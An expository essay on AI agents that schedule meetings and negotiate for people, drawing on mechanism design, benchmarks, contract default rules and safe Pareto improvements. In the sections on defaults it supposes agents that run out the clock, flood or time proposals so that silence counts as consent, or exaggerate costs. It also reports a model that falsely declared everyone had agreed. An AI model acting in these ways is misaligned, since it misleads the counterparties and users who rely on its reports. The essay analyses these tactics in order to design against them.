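Full disclosure finds the best slot only if the agents report inconvenience truthfully. Suppose Ana's agent rates Thursday's inconvenience to her at 10 instead of 6. The totals become 9 for Tuesday and 11 for Thursday, so she gets Tuesday. That lowers her inconvenience by 4 and raises Ben's by 6. Ben's agent can't check her agent's rating, but it can learn to exaggerate too and report 20 next time.

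People can also manipulate a schedule by blocking every slot except their favourite and relying on others to be flexible. If enough people do this, no common slot remains. *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) compares the tactic to a game of chicken.

Their remedy uses a tax that Edward Clarke described in 1971. Everyone reports their costs for each slot, and the meeting goes in the slot with the lowest total. Anyone whose report changed the result pays a tax equal to the harm that change did to the others.

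With honest reports, Thursday wins. Ana alone would have chosen Tuesday, which costs her 2 instead of 6, so Ben pays the 4 that his preference adds to her cost. He still comes out 2 ahead, since Thursday is worth 6 more to him than Tuesday. Ana pays nothing, because Ben alone would also have chosen Thursday.

If Ana instead claims 10, her report decides the outcome and Tuesday wins. Ben's inconvenience is then 7 instead of 1, so she pays a tax of 6 to spare herself 4 in inconvenience. Ben can't gain by lying either. If he understates his dislike of Tuesday to avoid the tax, he saves 4 in tax but gets a day that is 6 worse for him.

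This works whatever numbers the other side reports. Ana's tax is Ben's reported cost at the chosen slot minus his reported cost at the slot he would choose alone, and she can't influence the second figure. So her best slot, with the tax included, is the one with the lowest sum of her true cost and his reported cost. The procedure picks that slot if she reports honestly.

Neither Ana nor Ben can keep the 4 that Ben pays. Giving it to Ana would seem fair, since she has to put up with Thursday, but she would then have a reason to exaggerate. If she rated the inconvenience of Thursday at 7, Thursday would still win, with a total of 8 against 9, and Ben would owe her 5 instead of 4.

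The tax also doesn't stop people from lying together. Suppose Ana and Carla each slightly prefer Tuesday, Ben prefers Thursday by 6, and both women claim to prefer Tuesday by 10 each. Tuesday wins, and it would still have won if only one of them had taken part, so neither pays anything.

### Points instead of money

Colleagues would find such payments awkward even if they trusted the arithmetic. Ben would have to pay to keep a meeting off a bad day, and Ana, who would be inconvenienced, would get none of the money. People would have to put a price on collecting a child from school. A well-paid manager could also buy convenient hours more easily than an assistant. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, warned that the tax was attractive in theory but hard to use in practice.

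Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein replaced the money with convenience points, which an organisation gives out equally at regular intervals. People assign points to the slots they like, up to the number they hold, and the slot with the most points wins. The system then deducts the tax from their points. In one of their examples, three people choose a time of day.

| | Morning | Midday | Evening | Tax |
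|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Third person | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 5 | |

Midday wins. The third person prefers the morning and could get it by claiming that midday was worth nothing, but would then be taxed 5 points, leaving a gain of 2 instead of the 3 from being honest. The first person gains nothing from midday but keeps all 5 points, while the second has 1 left. Over many meetings, the points therefore work as a way of taking turns.

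The system comes in three versions. In the simplest, people rate the hours of the week once, and those ratings apply to every meeting. In the second, they rate time slots separately for each meeting, since some people are worth seeing at any hour. In the third, they rate entire schedules. This gives the best results, but the number of possible schedules grows so fast with each added meeting that it is practical only for a few meetings.

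All of this needs what Ephrati and colleagues call a closed system, such as a company. Somebody has to issue the points, stop people from trading them, and make sure that a point means roughly the same to everyone. Employees also have to attend meetings, whereas strangers can decline. The basic system also reads people's calendars so that nobody can hide a free hour. Ephrati and colleagues offer a more private variant in which people can rule out a slot only by showing a digitally signed receipt for a meeting that the system has already booked there. An outside appointment, such as a dentist's, would presumably have no receipt, so people couldn't use it to rule out a slot. In this variant, honesty is the best strategy only if the others are honest too.

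The proof that honesty is the best strategy also assumes that each decision stands alone and that losing a point to the tax is as bad as losing a point of convenience. In practice, a point is worth only what it can be used for later. Someone about to leave the company has no reason to save points and might as well exaggerate.

The choice of rule also affects fairness. Ephrati and colleagues maximise total convenience, and say they would prefer a schedule worth 0 to one person and 11 to another over one worth 5 to each. Nash's product rule would choose the second schedule. Employees who are repeatedly given inconvenient times will probably want to know which rule their company uses.

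### What language models do with a calendar

Zou and colleagues tested seven language models on 90 tasks. In each task, five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, had to schedule five meetings one after another, with three participants per meeting. The agents exchanged messages in ordinary language, and then each participant's agent entered the meeting in its own calendar. A meeting counted only if all three chose the same slot and the earlier meetings stayed consistent.

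The models placed between 77% and 93% of their meetings, depending on the model and on whether every appointment carried the same penalty for being moved. The full-disclosure program, which is ordinary code that exchanges numbers, placed all of them. The comparison slightly favors the program, because the models' instructions forbade them to share their penalty figures.

When every appointment cost the same to move, the average excess cost was at most 0.44. When costs differed, the average ranged from 0.24 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.49 for GPT-5.4 Mini. These figures leave out meetings the agents failed to schedule. Talking more didn't reliably reduce the excess cost.

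The benchmark also measures how evenly the agents share the burden, and GPT-5.4 Mini did worst on this too. But it counts only the burden beyond what people would bear under the schedule with the lowest total burden. If that schedule makes one person do all the moving, agents that find it still get a perfect score. Thursday would count as perfectly fair to Ana and Ben, though her burden is 6 and his is 1.

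Zou and colleagues measured privacy by asking each agent after every meeting how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed, and counting the correct changes. They treat this count as a lower bound on leakage because a separate check of the messages found more. Some appointments had sensitive labels, such as a visit to a clinic, but no agent revealed them.

GPT-5.4 Mini proposed slots and reported availability about as often as the other models, but it mentioned inconveniences or constraints on its own side in only 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the others. Withholding these details protected its principals' privacy, but it may also have deprived the other agents of the facts they needed to share the burden fairly. If Ben's agent says only that both days are possible, Ana's agent has no reason to give up Tuesday.

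This evidence comes largely from one model, and the instructions may explain part of it. The agents had instructions to describe difficulty only in general terms, which GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed more cautiously. Discretion also doesn't have to cause unfairness. When some appointments were harder to move than others, Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and shared the burden most evenly. A sensible compromise is for Ben's agent to say that Tuesday is hard and Thursday is easy, without saying why.

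An agent can also place every meeting and still serve its principal badly. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which Payne and colleagues released in May 2026, tests agents that arrange meetings or buy products for a user. It measures how much of the available value the agent secures for that user, and whether it goes about the task as a competent person would. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly all the tasks but often secured substantially less value than was available. An agent that accepts the first slot offered would produce this pattern, and its principal would see only that the meeting was booked.

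Agents find a shared free time much more often when they have a procedure to follow. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents private calendars and asked them to find 20 minutes when everybody was free, a task that didn't require moving any appointments. Four small or older models succeeded in 1% to 22.5% of 200 cases when the agents talked freely, and in 2% to 40% when they also had a structured record of the slots proposed and rejected. When the agents also followed fixed stages, from a rough search to specific proposals and then a vote, they succeeded in 42% to 63.5%. GPT-5-nano's success rate rose from 1% in free conversation to 42% with the full procedure. Principals whose agents often schedule together would probably gain more from agreeing on a procedure than from telling the agents to be cooperative.

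### One agent for everybody

If Ana and Ben used the same agent, it could see how inconvenient each option was for each of them and pick Thursday without bargaining. Blockit may already work somewhat like this when both people are customers. But a shared agent has to serve two people, and language models have mostly learned to serve one.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as shared assistants to several simulated users. Scheduling a meeting was the hardest of their tasks. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases, compared with 69.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A shared assistant still relies on users to tell it when they are free. When they revealed only part of their availability at first, GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.2% to 75%. Some weaker models booked a time before asking everyone. Success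 was also less likely with larger groups.

In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the right instructions with 86.8% accuracy when users' instructions conflicted, compared with 94.2% when they were compatible. In a different task, users kept asking for information they had no right to see, sometimes using tricks such as false claims of permission, and Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. Personal agents can leak information too, but Ana's agent doesn't have Ben's information unless Ben's agent shares it.

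The scores don't show which arrangement schedules better, because Yang and colleagues used different tasks from Zou and colleagues, and their results depended on which model played the users. A shared agent makes most sense inside an organisation that already holds everyone's calendar and can decide how to weigh people's interests. It still has to rely on what people tell it, so Ana can exaggerate to a shared agent as easily as to Ben's agent. For people from different organisations, separate agents that exchange rough estimates of how inconvenient each move would be seem safer.

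### Conflicts that remain

Suppose Ana has an operation on Tuesday and Ben has to appear in court on Thursday. That leaves no slot for their meeting, so a tax or a displacement rule can't settle the conflict. The agents can search the following week or suggest a phone call, if their mandates allow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide whether the meeting can wait or another person can attend.

An "immovable" appointment is often just one that someone marked that way. Ben's agent may not know whether his fixed commitment on Thursday is a court date or a gym class. Ben could answer in a few seconds, but his agent would have to interrupt him to ask. Electric Elves, an office system from around 2000, was designed to make this trade-off automatically.

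Every task in *CalBench* and *MASBench*, the two benchmarks in which each person has an agent, had a solution, so neither shows whether agents can recognise that no slot exists. Yang and colleagues saw Llama-3-70B declare that everyone agreed although one participant had explicitly reported a conflict. The model is old, but the error is worrying because booking a meeting that somebody can't attend is worse than reporting failure.

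Disputes about rank are also difficult because someone has to decide who ranks higher. Suppose Ana's director and Ben's biggest customer both want Thursday at ten. Ephrati and colleagues show how to give some people's preferences more weight while keeping honest reporting everyone's best strategy, and Yang and colleagues give each user a level of authority from 1 to 10. Both methods need somebody else to supply the ranking. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their fixed hierarchy as a recommendation, and argue that authority should come from an explicit policy and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decision.

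Within a company, a manager can write that policy. Ana and Ben don't share a manager, and each may sincerely believe their own visitor matters more. Their agents could still agree to ignore rank and either use a rule such as first come, first served or let whoever called the meeting decide.

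## Default rules for when agents fail to agree

A default rule is easiest to agree on before anyone knows whom it will favour. Once Ana's agent has sent the first proposal, Ben's agent has a reason to object to "first come, first served". People therefore mostly take their defaults from an employer, a marketplace's terms or the law. The table applies seven common defaults to Ana and Ben. Tuesday scores 9 for the two of them combined and Thursday, the best slot, scores 7, where lower is better.

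| Default | Result | Total cost | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo stands | No meeting | The value of the meeting | Whoever needs the meeting less |
| First come, first served | The first day anyone proposes | 9 or 7 | The faster agent |
| The convener decides | Tuesday, if Ana called the meeting | 9 | The convener |
| Fixed priority order | The higher-ranked person's day | 9 or 7 | The same person every time |
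| Lottery | Either day | 8 on average | Neither |
| Posted price | Thursday, if Ben pays 5 to change the day | 7 | Whoever cares most and can pay |
| Silence counts as consent | The day in the unanswered proposal | 9 or 7 | The proposer |

The posted price makes both people better off only if it is set at the right level, and whoever sets it doesn't know how much each of them would gain or lose from the move. Suppose the meeting takes place on Tuesday unless Ben pays Ana 5 to move it to Thursday. The move is worth 6 to Ben and leaves Ana 4 worse off before the payment, so each comes out 1 ahead. At a price of 3, Ana would lose from the move, and at 7, Ben wouldn't pay.

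When agents acting for strangers fail to agree, the usual default is to keep the status quo, because most of the other rules can commit people to something they never accepted. Judged by the value lost, though, it looks like the worst rule. If a meeting is worth 10 to each of two people, dropping it saves 7 in inconvenience and loses 20 in value.

A lottery needs a random result that neither agent can control. Cryptographers found a way to produce one in the early 1980s. Each agent secretly picks 0 or 1, adds some random text, and sends the other a hash, a short code computed from the pick and the text, so it can't change its pick later. Both then reveal their picks. If the picks match, the meeting is on Tuesday; otherwise, it is on Thursday. An agent that sees it has lost may refuse to reveal its pick, so the rule must count a refusal as a loss.

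### How a default changes the bargaining

A default affects the outcome even if nobody ever uses it, because each agent compares every offer with what its principal would get if the agents failed to agree. When no agreement means no sale, the Nash solution for the bicycle is a price of 120. If the marketplace instead completes the sale at a posted price of 130 whenever the agents fail to agree, the default gives the seller a gain of 30 and the buyer a gain of 10. Any lower price is worse for the seller, so her agent can reject offers below 130 and wait for the default.

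In a price negotiation like this one, the Nash solution gives each side what it would gain from an impasse plus half of whatever an agreement would add. If an impasse is worth *x* to the seller and *y* to the buyer, the seller's gain is

*x* + (40 − *x* − *y*)/2.

If the default is no sale, *x* and *y* are both 0, so the seller gains 20. If the default is a sale at the posted price, *x* is 30 and *y* is 10, which leaves nothing to bargain over. If the default is a sale at the posted price half the time and no sale otherwise, *x* is 15 and *y* is 5. The seller then gains 25, and the agents agree on 125 without using the default.

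A marketplace could let the buyer refuse the posted price of 130. That protects a buyer whose limit is 125, who would otherwise lose 5. A buyer whose limit is 140 would still accept 130 over no deal, so the seller's agent may still wait for the posted price. But the buyer's limit is hidden from the seller's agent, so waiting now risks losing the sale.

If the default is a lottery, the coin always decides the day of the meeting, unless Ben offers Ana a favour in return for Thursday. The lottery gives each of them 6 on average, if the meeting is worth 10 to each. Ana's agent therefore turns down Thursday, which would give her only 4, and Ben's agent turns down Tuesday, which would give him only 3. If failing to agree meant no meeting, both would prefer either day to nothing, and the Nash solution would be Thursday.

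So the harsher default can lead to the better day. Thursday gives the pair 13 in total, the lottery gives 12, and no meeting gives 0, so the harsher default is better for them only if their agents agree on Thursday more than 92% of the time. Bergemann and colleagues' agents closed between 86% and 98% of the possible price deals, which means either default could be better for the pair.

### Who gains from running out the clock

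An agent gains from delay when the default would give its principal more than the current offer. The seller's agent gains if the default is the posted price of 130 and the buyer offers less. Ana's agent gains if Ben's agent suggests Thursday and the default is a lottery. Without refusing openly, her agent can ask unnecessary questions, reopen a settled point, or answer slowly until time runs out.

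Language models may also miss a deadline when neither side wants to. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, covering issues such as salary and start date, within four to six minutes. Each message used up time at a rate of 150 words a minute. Agents running on GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also stated the time left. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a clock, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time.

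The offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, but agents that could see it were much more likely to accept one. The reason is less clear. Sehgal and colleagues found that a vague sense of urgency sometimes worked better than exact times, and that telling agents to track the time themselves helped some models and hurt others.

These results suggest that an agent that prefers the default could easily exploit a deadline by filling the time with friendly text, though the experiment didn't test this. At 150 words a minute, a 300-word message uses up two of the four minutes in the shortest negotiations, and an opponent without a clock might not react. Limiting the number of messages prevents this but strengthens whoever makes the last offer. Giving each side a separate clock, as in chess, avoids part of the problem because a long message uses up only the sender's time. In any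 case, principals should make sure their agents are told how much time is left with every message.

Agents can exploit rules about silence in similar ways. If silence counts as consent, the latest unanswered proposal becomes the default. Ana's agent could wait until midnight to propose Tuesday and allow an hour for a reply, or send so many proposals that Ben's agent misses one. Ben's agent may also be silent because of an outage or because Ben switched it off.

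The law has long been wary of rules that treat silence as acceptance. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man who wanted his nephew's horse wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his. The nephew never replied, and the court found no contract. Courts sometimes treat silence as acceptance, such as when the parties' earlier dealings give it that meaning. A marketplace or employer can also write its own rule.

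Treating silence as refusal is safer, but it lets an agent block a proposal just by being slow to reply. For calendars, a reasonable compromise is to count silence as consent only if the other agent has confirmed that it received the proposal and the time to reply includes some working hours. A mistake about a time slot is usually easy to undo. The same rule would be harder to justify for a sale.

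### Majoritarian and penalty defaults

Lawyers have the same problem when a contract leaves something out. The traditional answer is a majoritarian default, which fills the gap with whatever most parties would have wanted and saves them from writing the term themselves. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes choose a term that at least one side doesn't want. That side then has to ask for a different term, which reveals something the other side needs to know. They called this a penalty default.

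One example is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late with a broken shaft. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Under this rule, a miller who has a lot at stake needs to tell the carrier beforehand.

Suppose, for example, that a courier delivers bicycles late one time in ten but could prevent all delays by spending an extra 5 per delivery. For nine buyers in ten, a delay costs 10, so the extra care would save each of them only 1 on average. The tenth buyer needs the bicycle for a race and would lose 200 from a delay, so the extra care would save her 20 on average.

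If the courier has to compensate every loss in full, the tenth buyer has no reason to mention the race. The courier can't tell the buyers apart and expects to pay an average of 2.9 in compensation per delivery, so it doesn't spend the 5 on extra care. If compensation is capped at 10, the tenth buyer faces an average uncovered loss of 19, so she has a reason to tell the courier about the race and pay for extra care. The other nine buyers don't pay for care they don't need.

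A majoritarian default for agents has to be simple. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, argue that a default can win wide acceptance only if it works across very different contexts. Their example is a damages rule that a court can apply knowing only the market price and the contract price. By this standard, "no agreement, no sale" and "the earliest common slot" are good defaults, since any agent can apply them. Most pairs would want "the least inconvenient slot", but finding it requires figures that agents keep private.

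Penalty defaults seem most useful for questions of authority, because only the agent's own side knows what the agent is allowed to agree to. A marketplace could treat an agent's acceptance as binding unless the agent has said at the start that a human must approve the deal, a condition it can state in one sentence. The man who came for Matt Robb's keyboard would then have had either a firm deal or a warning that it still needed approval.

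A penalty default is less useful for the meeting because it makes an agent disclose a problem but doesn't ensure that the agent is honest about it. The rule might be that the convener's day stands unless the other agent reports a serious difficulty. Ben's agent would then have to mention that Tuesday is hard for him, but it could say the same if Tuesday were only slightly annoying.

Another objection is that the informed side may prefer the penalty to the consequences of speaking. If the courier has no competitors and charges more than 19 for extra care that costs it 5, the tenth buyer will keep quiet about the race. An agent that admits its principal is in a hurry takes a similar risk. People may also leave a gap deliberately because raising the issue could ruin the deal, and a harsh default forces them to argue about it.

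Penalty defaults can also punish people who don't know the rule. This matters less between agents, which can check the rules every time, but the principal who bears the penalty may never have heard of the rule. I think this is a strong reason for marketplaces to apply penalty defaults only when the agent's provider, and not just its user, has agreed to them.

Finally, it is hard to know which default is best. Eric Posner criticised economic theories of contract for giving indeterminate answers. Ayres replied that he and Gertner had acknowledged this difficulty, since in their model the best rule can depend on subtle differences in each side's cost of negotiating a term. Agents may reduce this problem by making terms very easy to state. That would also make the choice of default less important, at least for the terms agents discuss.

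### Making failure cheaper

The defaults above change how agents bargain, often helping one side at the other's expense. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for changes that leave neither side worse off, however the agents would otherwise have bargained. A change that helps somebody and hurts nobody is a Pareto improvement. These improvements are "safe" because the principals don't need to predict what their agents will do.

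In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. If both claim the desert and send armies, they go to war and each loses 3. If only one claims it, that country gains 2 and the other gains nothing. If neither does, each gains 1. The countries can tell both commissions to leave the armies at home but to treat a double claim as if each country would still lose 3. The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same claims. But a double claim now ends peacefully, and each country gains 1 instead of losing 3.

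The same idea applies to scheduling a meeting. Suppose each agent can either insist on its principal's preferred day or yield. The meeting is again worth 10 to each person, and if both agents yield, they toss a coin. Each pair of figures gives Ana's gain, then Ben's.

| Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists | Insists | No meeting: 0, 0 | Coin toss: 6, 6 |
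| Insists | Yields | Tuesday: 8, 3 | Tuesday: 8, 3 |
| Yields | Insists | Thursday: 4, 9 | Thursday: 4, 9 |
| Yields | Yields | Coin toss: 6, 6 | Coin toss: 6, 6 |

Only the first row changes, and it is better for both people. But the agents must still be told to value that row at 0. If they valued it at 6, each would do better by insisting, whatever the other did, so both would always insist and a coin toss would decide every meeting. That would hurt Ben if his agent had usually been getting him Thursday. With the value kept at 0, the agents should yield as often as before, and the coin toss replaces only the meetings they would have lost. If both agents insist at the same time in one meeting out of six, Ana and Ben each gain 1 on average.

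Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the agents. First, an agent never chooses an option if another one is better whatever the other side does, and removing the worse option doesn't affect its choice among the rest. This assumption matters in the desert example, where having an army is always better than not having one. Second, agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

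Both sides must also be able to see each other's instructions and rely on them. Each instruction applies only if the other side has adopted a matching one, since otherwise a country that left its army at home could be invaded. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that under these conditions the new instructions can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither principal gains by changing its instructions alone, if the original arrangement gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself.

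The assumption about labels is doubtful for language models, which often respond to wording. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested a similar assumption using threats. Someone might threaten to spend 100 dollars on negative advertisements unless a business leaves a market. The business owner can tell his agent to take a threat to burn 100 dollars just as seriously. The person making the threat can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting their way. If they carry out that threat, they lose their own money but don't harm the business.

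Across 101 scenarios, instructing a model to treat the two threats alike worked much worse than additional training or a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model checks for a harmless threat, rewrites it as the ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. There it can't see that the original threat was harmless, since knowing this might make it less willing to give in. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, a very old model, so newer ones may follow a plain instruction better. Ana and Ben would still have to check that their agents treat a coin toss as they would a lost meeting.

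A bigger problem is that the principals know a double refusal now leads only to a coin toss, which gives Ana a reason to choose a more stubborn agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests joining such an arrangement only if the other side demands no more than it would have without the arrangement. That is hard to check, because it depends on what the other side would have done in a situation that never arose.

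*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies programs that bargain as usual and switch to a better outcome only if the bargaining fails. It gives conditions under which self-interested agents would choose to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that these conditions depend on each agent's beliefs about opponents who refuse to take part, and on precise checks of how the other program would have behaved. Today's personal agents generally can't check each other this way. More transparency doesn't always help, because it also makes it easier for an agent to commit credibly to an aggressive demand.

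There may also be several safe improvements to choose from. Replacing the lost meetings with Tuesday would also be safe, but Ana would prefer Tuesday and Ben would prefer Thursday, so they could end up arguing about which to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a principal can accept whichever safe improvement the other side wants and still do no worse than before. In a symmetrical situation, an even-handed choice such as a coin toss may also be obvious enough that nobody objects.

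Payments can remove the need to give agents false values. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve. Each player loses 9 if both dare and gains 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gains 5 and the other gains 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second player would never concede alone.

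The players agree in advance that if the first chooses to dare and the second to swerve, the second will concede and receive 3 from the first, leaving them with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. With similar arrangements for the other outcomes, every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the loss of 9 becomes a loss of 2. Because all the payoffs shift in the same proportion, each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements considerably more common. To use them, the players need an outcome with a larger total and a reliable way to pay each other.

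A marketplace or employer is probably best placed to try any of this. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to a designer who chooses the rules for other people and can sometimes tell that one set is better without predicting how they will play. A company that runs both agents could enforce the instructions itself, so Ana and Ben wouldn't have to inspect each other's software. For agents from different providers, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores commitments that others can verify afterwards, such as a promise not to take certain actions. Others could then detect a broken promise, but it may be too late to save the meeting.

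## When an agent should ask its own human

Suppose Ben's agent still can't tell whether his fixed appointment on Thursday is a court date or a gym class, and Thursday is the only day Ana can meet this week. If the agent agrees to Thursday and the appointment is a gym class, Ben gets his meeting. If it is a court date, he loses 30 points, on the same scale as before, because he has to sort out the conflict. If the agent asks him first, he loses 5 points for the time and interruption.

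Let *p* be the agent's confidence that Thursday is fine. If it agrees without asking, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × 30. If it asks, and Ben answers correctly and at once, the cost is always 5. Writing *L* for the loss from acting wrongly and *c* for the attention cost, the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

The threshold here is 1 − 5/30, or about 0.83. An agent that is 90% sure expects to lose 3 by acting, so it should act without asking Ben. At 70% it expects to lose 9, so it should ask him.

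This rule is a simplified form of one in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which was developed for software assistants in general. The original includes a third option, doing nothing, which for Ben's agent means turning Thursday down. If the meeting is worth 10 to Ben, the options compare as follows.

| Agent's choice | If it is a gym class | If it is a court date |
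|---|---|---|
| Agree to Thursday | 10 | −30 |
| Ask Ben first | 5 | −5 |
| Turn Thursday down | 0 | 0 |

The agent now has two thresholds. It should turn Thursday down if its confidence is below 0.5, ask between 0.5 and 0.83, and agree above that. So it shouldn't ask when it is nearly sure of the answer, whether yes or no. If Ben is busy and the penalty for asking him is above 7.5, asking is never the best choice, however unsure the agent is.

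Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in the middle, LookOut asked the user, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Users could set both thresholds. LookOut also waited before offering help, longer for long messages, because people disliked offers that came while they were still reading. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it.

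When a message was too vague to identify a day, LookOut showed the most likely week instead of guessing the day. Ben's agent can do something similar by telling Ana's agent that Thursday is possible but unconfirmed. This doesn't commit Ben, and it may hold the slot until there is a better time to ask him.

### Delay, reversible steps and false confidence

The basic rule assumes that Ben replies instantly. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Ana fills the slot while Ben's agent waits for his answer. The range in which asking is best then shrinks from 0.5–0.83 to about 0.63–0.78, because some meetings Ben would have approved no longer happen.

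Waiting for people accounts for 80% of delays in sessions with Claude at Anthropic, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*. By August, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

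These agents mostly do office work and don't bargain with strangers, but the figures suggest that *c* isn't fixed. If several of Ben's agents each assume that *c* is 5, but it is really 8 for the tenth question of the day, that question isn't worth asking. Someone with many agents needs a single queue for the agents' questions, or at least an agent that tracks how many the others have asked.

A mistake that Ben can undo has a smaller *L*. Suppose the agent books Thursday and sends Ben a note. If the booking is a mistake, he has an 80% chance of noticing in time to cancel, in which case he loses 3. Otherwise he loses the full 30. The average loss from a mistake is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 30 = 8.4, and asking is never the best choice. The agent should book the slot if its confidence is above about 0.46. This assumes that reading a note takes Ben almost no effort, which is plausible if he can read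 it whenever he likes.

An agent can't undo a disclosure, such as giving a buyer the seller's home address. An acceptance that binds the principal is also hard to undo, although a marketplace could allow an hour to cancel.

Overconfidence is harder to correct for. The rule works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. Suppose it is right only 70% of the time. It thinks that acting will cost Ben 3 on average, but the real figure is 9, so failing to ask costs him an average of 4 each time. An underconfident agent asks him too often.

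OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after its initial training, but less closely after the training that turned it into an assistant. Newer models may do better, but multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model knows what Ben would want.

An agent can compare its past confidence with Ben's answers and adjust. But it gets answers mainly when it asks, and it may never hear about mistakes that Ben doesn't notice, so it should occasionally ask even when it is confident. Checking one confident decision in 20 costs Ben an average of 0.25 per decision, which seems worthwhile to learn whether the other 19 are safe.

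### Which question to ask during a negotiation

Suppose the bicycle's buyer would pay 25 extra for delivery. The seller's agent doesn't know whether the trouble of delivering it would cost her 5 or 45, and each is equally likely, so agreeing without asking gains her nothing on average. If the agent asks, it can agree only when delivery would cost her 5, which gains her 20 half the time. Her answer is therefore worth 10 on average, twice what it costs to get.

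The seller's answer is useful only if the buyer wants delivery. Suppose it would then be worth 10, and the burden of interrupting her is 5 on the same scale. If there is a 40% chance that the buyer wants delivery, the expected value of her answer is 4, less than the burden of asking. Her agent should ask the buyer's agent first, because that doesn't interrupt a person, and ask her only if the buyer is interested.

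In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding (2015) turned this idea into a full procedure. Their agent has a rough idea of how much its user would like each possible deal and how likely the counterparty is to accept it. At any point, it can pay a cost to learn exactly what one deal is worth to the user. The value of proposing a deal is

*aU* + (1 − *a*)*α*,

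where *U* is its worth to the user, *a* is the chance that the counterparty accepts, and *α* is what the agent expects to get if the counterparty refuses. When *a* is small, *U* hardly affects the result, and neither does a question about it.

The agent then scores each deal. The score is the guaranteed result that would be exactly as good as asking about the deal and then taking whichever is better, the deal or that guaranteed result. The agent asks about the deal with the highest score, updates its best option, and repeats this until no remaining score is higher than the value of its best option. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 that this is the best way to search closed boxes when opening each one costs money, and Baarslag and Gerding showed that their problem has the same form.

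In the paper's example, an agent is buying software for Alice, and each outcome is scored from 0 to 1 by its value to her. Ending without a deal scores 0.2, each question the agent asks her subtracts 0.2, and the negotiation is about to end.

| Deal | Worth to Alice | Chance the supplier accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Between 0 and 1 | Certain | 0.37 |
| Second | Between 0.4 and 0.6 | Certain | 0.30 |
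| Third | Between 0.8 and 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The first two deals are worth the same on average, but the agent can learn much more by asking about the first, so it starts there and never asks about the second. It accepts the first deal if Alice values it above 0.325. Otherwise it asks about the third deal and proposes that one.

In simulations, Baarslag and Gerding compared the procedure with asking at random, asking about everything, and asking about the deals with the highest expected value after costs. Across 200 scenarios with ten possible deals each, it beat all three when a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. When questions were free, asking about everything did equally well. At a cost of about 0.65, the agent did best to ask nothing and walk away.

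These results depend on a demanding rule that the agent may not propose or accept a deal until the user has valued it, because an unknown deal might be worse than none. In Alice's case, only the first deal carries that risk. If the agent could propose the third deal without asking, it would get 0.525 on average, compared with about 0.35 under the procedure, so it would do best to ask Alice no questions.

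The simulated users also gave exact answers, and the agent knew the true range of their preferences. Real people give vaguer answers, but one answer can tell the agent about more than one deal. If the seller says she won't deliver, her agent can rule out every deal that includes delivery. Baarslag and Gerding suggest that asking how much the user cares about each issue could work better when preferences have a simple structure.

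An agent that asks its human during the bargaining knows which deals are still realistic. A long interview beforehand would spend most of its questions on deals that never come up. To limit the delay, the agent can keep negotiating while it waits for an answer. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes a 2020 international contest designed to allow this. Each agent started with a partial ranking of the possible deals and could learn more by asking a simulated user, at a penalty. One process handled the questions while another handled the negotiation.

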